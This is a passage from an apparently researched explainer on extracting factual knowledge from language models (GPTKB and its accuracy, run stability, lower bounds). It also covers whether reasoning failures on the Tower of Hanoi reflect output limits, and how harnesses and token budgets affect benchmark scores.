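The same model then identifies which objects are named entities, such as MIT, and filters out the rest, such as dates and descriptive phrases. Early versions without this step drifted into translations and other facts about language. Each new entity joins a queue, and the program prompts the model for triples about each one in turn. The chain reached Kyoto within three steps.

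A clean-up stage then merges different names for the same relation, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and some duplicate entries for people, but it misses many other duplicates. The River Elbe, for example, appears under five names, with a length of 1,094 km in three entries and 1,091 km in two.

The researchers stopped the program once it had followed chains of up to ten steps. It had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million of them. These facts came to 101 million triples, about 35 for each entity that yielded any. The work took 27 hours and cost $3,500 in fees, trial runs included.

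The prompt probably had a strong effect on how many triples the model produced for each subject. Hu and colleagues had found that, without guidance, it produced similar numbers for famous and obscure subjects. The version of the prompt reprinted in a later study, with small changes, suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the finished knowledge base, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. These counts seem to reflect the suggested lengths more than how much the model has stored about each subject.

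### Three versions and their accuracy

The second version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used the stronger GPT-4.1. For the third version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method and used GPT-5.1 to supply the facts and GPT-5 mini to disambiguate the entities.

The earlier versions identified entities by name alone, which confused the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a number and a short description, and the program includes the description in the prompt when it asks for facts. Whenever a name comes up, a model compares it with similar entries to determine whether the entity is new. This is slow, because the program has to settle some names before it can process others, but it improves accuracy. A version that relied on names alone listed 365 entities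 as members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number of countries was 21.

The table gives the results of the three runs, with accuracy from automatic checks of 1,000 triples each:

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
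| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Fees | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

For the first version, a program searched the web for each triple and gave the top five text snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which judged whether they supported the triple. "Plausible" means the snippets neither confirmed nor contradicted it. Most of GPT-4o mini's triples got this verdict, so the true error rate could be far above 8%. For v1.5, few triples remained undecided, and the share of false ones was much higher. The check may have reached a firm verdict more often, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4.1 made more mistakes. People who examined 100 of GPT-4.1's triples found 75% correct and 14% incorrect.

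The improvement in version 2.0 also comes partly from the fact that its judge could read a description of each entity. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the descriptions, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. A triple about "Munich" is hard to confirm if one doesn't know which Munich it concerns. The earlier versions had no descriptions, so 80.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with 75.5%. For readers who use the descriptions, 92.8% is the relevant figure, and human judges found a similar share true, 94.5% of 200 triples.

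Many of these facts are obscure. In GPTKB 2.0, 56% of the entities occur only once, and an estimated 37% are missing from Wikidata. Web searches confirmed that about 90% of the missing entities exist. Asking about one subject after another can therefore bring out rare facts that would seldom appear in an answer to a general question.

### Does the process end?

None of the three general runs shows that the process ends by itself. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether it does by telling the models to stay within one topic small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of German companies. Razniewski also worked on all versions of GPTKB.

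With GPT-4.1 mini and English prompts, all ten runs on each topic stopped because no new entities were left to ask about. The Babylon runs took about three hours and found an average of 1,670 entities and 11,671 triples. The runs on the television series found only 163 entities.

Among the other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished both of their runs on Babylon in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, a European model, were still running after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities and strayed to subjects such as Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Most of its triples were invented. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to the name of a Babylonian king, and each longer name counted as a new entity.

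Whether GPT-4.1 mini finished also depended on the prompt's language. It finished in seven of ten languages, but not in Italian, German or French. In Italian, it kept producing slight variations on the same subject, such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period.

A run that never ends therefore doesn't show that a model has endless facts, because the model may only be able to produce endless names. Giordano and Razniewski point out that a single topic of this kind could keep a general run from finishing. They suggest that a topic usually finishes within about 20 layers of first appearing. By that standard, ten layers are too few to exhaust even the topics that the first two versions of GPTKB reached early.

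### Do repeated runs find the same facts?

Repeated runs on Babylon found similar numbers of entities but not the same ones. Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap of exact names between two runs as

J = (names in both runs) / (names in at least one run)

The average J was 0.33. J is the number of shared entities divided by the number in the combined list, so if two lists are equally long, a J of 0.33 means that about half of each list also appears in the other, not about a third, as the paper interprets it. A second run with exactly the same settings thus adds roughly 50% more names.

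Some of these are only new wordings, but apparently most are not. Of 1,060 entities that appeared in the first run but not the second, only 152 had a near match in the second. The runs often differed because one missed an entity that led to others. If a run never mentions the one entity whose triples would have led to Yahweh, it never reaches Yahweh. The number of facts about an entity also varied between runs. One run listed 14 triples about King Hammurabi, and another listed the same 14 plus 26 more.

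Changing the starting point made no more difference than repeating the run, and neither did setting the software to choose tokens more randomly. Changes of language or model mattered more. The last column below shows the share of entities that had a match in the other run with at least nearly the same meaning:

| What varied between runs | Exact overlap (J) | Near matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
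| Starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| More random choice of tokens | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Translation errors account for some of the low overlap between languages, but they can't explain why the Turkish run found 412 entities and the Russian run about 6,000. Every run used the same weights, so the language of a prompt can greatly change how much of what a model has learned appears in its answers.

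Well-known entities were the most stable. In the Babylon runs, the share of near matches rose from 48.7% for entities missing from Wikidata to 72.3% for the most popular quarter.

To get a more stable list, Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only triples that appear in at least three of ten runs. This form of voting, like voting on a single question, removes both accidental inventions and true facts that the model rarely states. Someone who wants as many facts as possible would instead combine all ten lists and check them. The study didn't test accuracy, so it doesn't show how many true facts either choice would gain or lose.

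### Why the result is a lower bound

Hu and colleagues say methods like theirs give a lower bound on a model's knowledge, since a better prompt might bring out more. The prompt also suggests how many facts to give, and the program reaches an entity only if some earlier answer mentions it.

Marriages show how much a run can miss. The first GPTKB has 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, but the spouse's entry names the first person in return for only 8,000 of them. Some of this gap could come from different spellings of a name or from spouses the program never asked about. The rest fits the reversal curse, in which a model can state a link in one direction but not the other.

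Different models also list different numbers of facts about the same subjects. In a preliminary test for GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5 mini 33 and GPT-5 nano 8. The smallest model has probably stored less, but it may also have learned to give shorter lists, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the counts alone.

A comparison with storage capacity suggests that the bound could be very loose. Press reports put GPT-4o mini at about 8 billion parameters, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. That would be 79 parameters for every triple in the first GPTKB. Hu and colleagues calculate from the experiments with invented biographies that a model needs as few as four parameters per triple. At that rate, all 101 million triples would fit into about a twentieth of the weights. A real model also has to store language, procedures and much else, so the remaining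 weights needn't hold facts of this kind.

The number of triples isn't a lower bound, because it includes false ones. True triples can also be guesses, since a model that has never read about a particular film director may correctly guess that she is American. Only triples that are both true and hard to guess give a valid lower bound, and none of the three versions counts those separately.

### Facts that never meet

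Even a complete list of stored facts would leave out conclusions that follow from combining two of them. J Bostock, replying to kavya in *kavya's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that has learned separately that A leads to B and that B leads to C. It can combine these facts only if both are active at the same time, either in the network's activations or in the text. Combining them doesn't change its weights, so it has to work out the link from A to C again the next time.

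GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts that it had learned separately, which gives this argument some support. But "never combined" is too strong as a general rule. Training adjusts the same weights on all the texts, so a model may pick up a pattern that no single text contains. The argument fits rare facts better, since the model has seen each one only a few times.

The number of possible combinations is enormous. A million facts make

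1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs

If a model wrote 500 tokens about each pair, the output would cost about $12.5 billion at GPT-6 Astra's price. No user will ask about more than a tiny fraction of the pairs.

*Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge haven't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argues that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Cowen recalls joking in 2023 that the models had made such connections and people just hadn't asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

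The essayist Gwern offers a possible explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*. Current models don't learn from what they write, because their weights stay fixed. They also do nothing between prompts, whereas people keep thinking when they have no task. People sometimes have ideas about things they haven't considered for years. Gwern suggests that the brain may keep retrieving two memories at random and bring the result to mind if it is interesting.

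A program could imitate this by drawing two random passages from a store of text and having one model look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second model would score the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas would go back into the store, where they could form new pairs, so the program could build up combinations of three or more facts without searching for them directly.

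Almost all pairs would yield nothing useful, and Gwern calls the computation spent trying them a "daydreaming tax". Gwern roughly guesses that it might multiply the computation a task needs by up to 20, or perhaps by 100, and presents the whole scheme as an example of what an answer might look like, not as an established theory.

The search can be smaller if the two facts have something in common, as in Patel's example. A knowledge base like GPTKB can list everything linked to the same symptom with one database query. If each of a million facts shares an entity with 100 others, there are 50 million pairs to examine instead of 500 billion. But Gwern suspects that the most valuable connections may be between distant subjects, in which case this search would miss them.

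Judging the ideas could be as hard as finding them. If the second model wrongly approved one worthless pair in a thousand, 500 billion pairs would produce about 500 million false discoveries. Repeated sampling has the same selection problem on a far smaller scale.

Patel's premise is now outdated. By 2026, models had produced new results in mathematics, so they can make connections that nobody had published. People overlook connections too, and many had seen accurate maps of the Atlantic coasts before anyone proposed continental drift. But when a person gives a model a problem, the problem indicates which facts might be relevant, and a long reasoning trace can bring them together. Success on such problems supports Cowen's joking reply that people hadn't asked. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would find if nobody chose the question, which Gwern's loop would test. The essay proposes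 prompts for the loop but reports no trial of it.

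## When a model fails a long task, is the length limit to blame?

Some tasks can't be spread over separate answers, because each step depends on the one before and a single mistake spoils the result. A model that fails such a task may have run out of tokens, stopped early because it was trained to be brief, lost track of what it was doing, or lacked the skill. In 2025 researchers argued over which of these explained models' failures on a simple puzzle. The same question now arises when models are tested on work that takes people hours.

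### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore

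M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves with 10 disks and 32,767 with 15. If the model writes each move in about 10 tokens, the 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens, more than twice what GPT-6 Astra may write in one response.

The puzzle tests a skill more than stored facts. The prompt gives the rules, and the standard solution is so well known that most models have probably learned it. Each move is easy to find. The prompts in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explain one way to find it, by writing the move's number in binary and finding the position of the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the last 1 in third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The puzzle is hard for a model because it has to do hundreds of these steps without a mistake.

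### The claim of collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers, and in Blocks World, the player rebuilds stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

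The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, each compared with a version that doesn't reason first. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both versions scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, although most were well below the length limit. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

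They also put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. So the models weren't failing because they didn't know the method. (The same test on Checker Jumping is less informative, because the algorithm supplied there was a search through possible moves, which still left the model with most of the work.)

### The case for blaming the limits

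*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) appeared as a reply a few days later and blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen had the idea, ran the tests and noticed an important mistake in River Crossing, but credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the contribution statement, Claude deserved to be first author, and Lawsen removed its name only because the preprint server doesn't allow AI authors.

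The mistake in River Crossing was serious. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models had run into limits on length, real or perceived. In one replication, a model broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also pointed out how harsh it is to reject a long answer for a single error. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, the chance of a flawless answer of T tokens is

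P = p^T

For 10,000 tokens and p = 0.9999, this is about 37%. With p = 0.999, it is less than 0.005%. Lawsen did not accept this as proof that long tasks are beyond language models, since a model may notice its limits and adapt. These are the figures for the Tower of Hanoi at 10 tokens a move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token limit | Chance of no error at p = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
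| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | practically 0 |

The list of moves thus fits within the limit for up to 12 disks, if the reasoning before it is short. An earlier version of the comment put the maximum at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The earlier version also claimed to use 5 tokens a move when its formulas used 10. The corrected comment makes a much weaker argument. It concedes that most models fail well before the limit and suggests that they stop too soon because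 they misjudge how much they can write.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. In a few trials, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models have learned the method, which nobody had seriously doubted. But they could have written such a famous program from memory without being able to carry out the steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use software tools in the test for a similar reason.

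### Where the first errors occur

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main claim because the models' accuracy had begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. Listing the 255 moves needed for eight disks takes up only 4% of the token limit.

The errors also came early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures), and with ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that merely stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves. The early errors are therefore good evidence that neither the output limit nor trained brevity was the main cause of failure at these sizes.

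The results also don't fit the constant error rate that p^T assumes. If the first error comes at move 45 on average, a constant rate would mean the model gets about one move in 45 wrong. It would then complete the 31 moves for five disks only half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. It also sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Something about the larger puzzles makes each move less reliable, even early in the list.

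Random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When R1 always picked the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

### Solving the puzzle in smaller pieces

If answer length were the problem, dividing the puzzle into short answers should solve it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous answer had reached. Over ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

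One weakness of the stepwise test is that a model starting from a position in the middle of the puzzle has to work out where it is, whereas a model continuing its own list can use the pattern in its earlier moves. This extra difficulty may cause some of the failures. But the result is still strong evidence against the output limit as the explanation, since each answer was short.

The same researchers repeated River Crossing using only solvable cases. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of people the boat holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which has far fewer valid solutions. Since the model could write about 200 correct moves in one answer when the pattern was simple,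 length alone can't explain its failures with eight disks, which require a list of 255 moves.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, checked for truncation directly. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models up to 30,000 tokens for puzzles of at most eight disks. No answer reached the cap, and the models collapsed anyway. (The paper's formula for the largest puzzle that fits is wrong and relies on the assumption that Lawsen withdrew, but this doesn't matter when nothing was cut off.)

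Su and colleagues then let the versions without built-in reasoning play move by move. The software blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after each move. The model could also see all its earlier moves. It no longer had to keep track of the disks or write a long list, yet it failed on puzzles with fewer disks than before. It often returned to a position it had already visited and repeated the same moves from there. As the number of disks grew, its choices became less like the best moves and less like random ones, so it seems to have followed fixed habits that didn't suit the position. They ran each test only once and tested only two models in this format, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

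### What holds up, and how later systems do

Lawsen was right about River Crossing and about puzzles too large for the token limit, and Shojaee and colleagues removed both. But the output limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, as Shojaee and colleagues argued. The models had learned the method and had ample room to write out the solution, yet still made mistakes in carrying it out. This finding covers only a few models from 2025 and one kind of task, and the success with 100 pairs in River Crossing makes it hard to read the results as evidence of a general limit on how many steps a model can take.

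A system that checks each step can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that showed signs of confusion. By the p^T formula, applied to moves instead of tokens, even a 50% chance of finishing without an error requires fewer than one wrong move in 1.5 million. No single answer has to be that reliable, because the voting removes most mistakes before they affect the next step. Gemini's stepwise attempts had no such check, so one mistake was enough to make an attempt fail.

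Newer models also do well on at least one of the other puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on Blocks World, even in a disguised version, and that its reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models reasoned less as puzzles became too hard. The two studies used different sets of puzzles, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model. Success on Blocks World also doesn't show that current models can solve the eight-disk puzzle unaided.

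To keep the length limit from causing failures, *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit into a model's output. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, it stops the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. That solution takes about 3,060 tokens before any reasoning, at an estimated 12 tokens a move. Accuracy across 101 models still fell sharply as the problems became more complex. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group, which also includes Sudoku and other logic puzzles.

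### What the software keeps in the context

In longer tasks, a model acts many times, and the software around it, called a harness, controls what input the model receives before each action. This is called context management. The harness can keep the whole history, drop the oldest part, or replace it with a summary (compaction). It can also keep or discard the model's earlier reasoning.

These choices made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports scores from September 2026 for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model write notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management, which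 preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. With equal effort, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra's weights were the same throughout, so that gap comes from the harness.

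Astra did better with the Provider Adapter, but not because it could use more tokens. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored far higher with the adapter than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort. At that setting, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably comes mainly from how the adapter handles the game's history.

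OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what can go wrong without these features. In July, OpenAI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

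The model can make little use of stored facts here, because the games are new to it. It learns their rules while playing, and those rules exist only in the context, so the model loses them if the harness deletes that text. The standard harness therefore also tests whether a model can write good notes for itself. ARC Prize considers this fair because it believes a future general intelligence should manage with the same minimal interface. It now publishes both scores.

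Models can only be compared fairly when they are tested in the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### Testing one model at several token budgets

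Evaluators can find out whether a limit is holding a model back by raising the limit and testing again. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the firm Irregular, found signs that small budgets understate what recent models can do in computer security. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reports how performance changes as the budget grows. These budgets count everything a model reads and writes over a whole task, including many separate requests, so they can be far larger than the model's context window.

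AISI measures security tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is uncertain because, as AISI notes elsewhere, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. A separate simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, gives more direct evidence, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

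A model needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. According to AISI, it uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may be weak evidence about the model's skill.

More tokens don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study behind much of this, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than usual. The software summarised the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens, and the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. These are the average gains over the top of the usual range:

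| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

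The gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. The usual range for TerminalBench starts below 1 million tokens, so AISI can also describe 10 million as ten times a typical budget and report continued improvement.

A larger token budget doesn't replace a better model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, finds that the benefit of extra tokens shrinks and eventually levels off. Models trained with more computation scored higher at every budget. By its estimate, making up for a nine-tenths cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model is used.

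AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. That would explain why they help more with many skills than with recalling stored facts, which a model can't check without search. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens, which fits this explanation, although the benchmark tests judgement as well as medical knowledge.

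The 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam don't show how many stored facts the extra tokens brought out, even though the models had no tools and many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The exam mixes recall with reasoning, and much of the gain from a larger budget may come from extra guesses, as with pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was right, even one that the model later replaced. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't.
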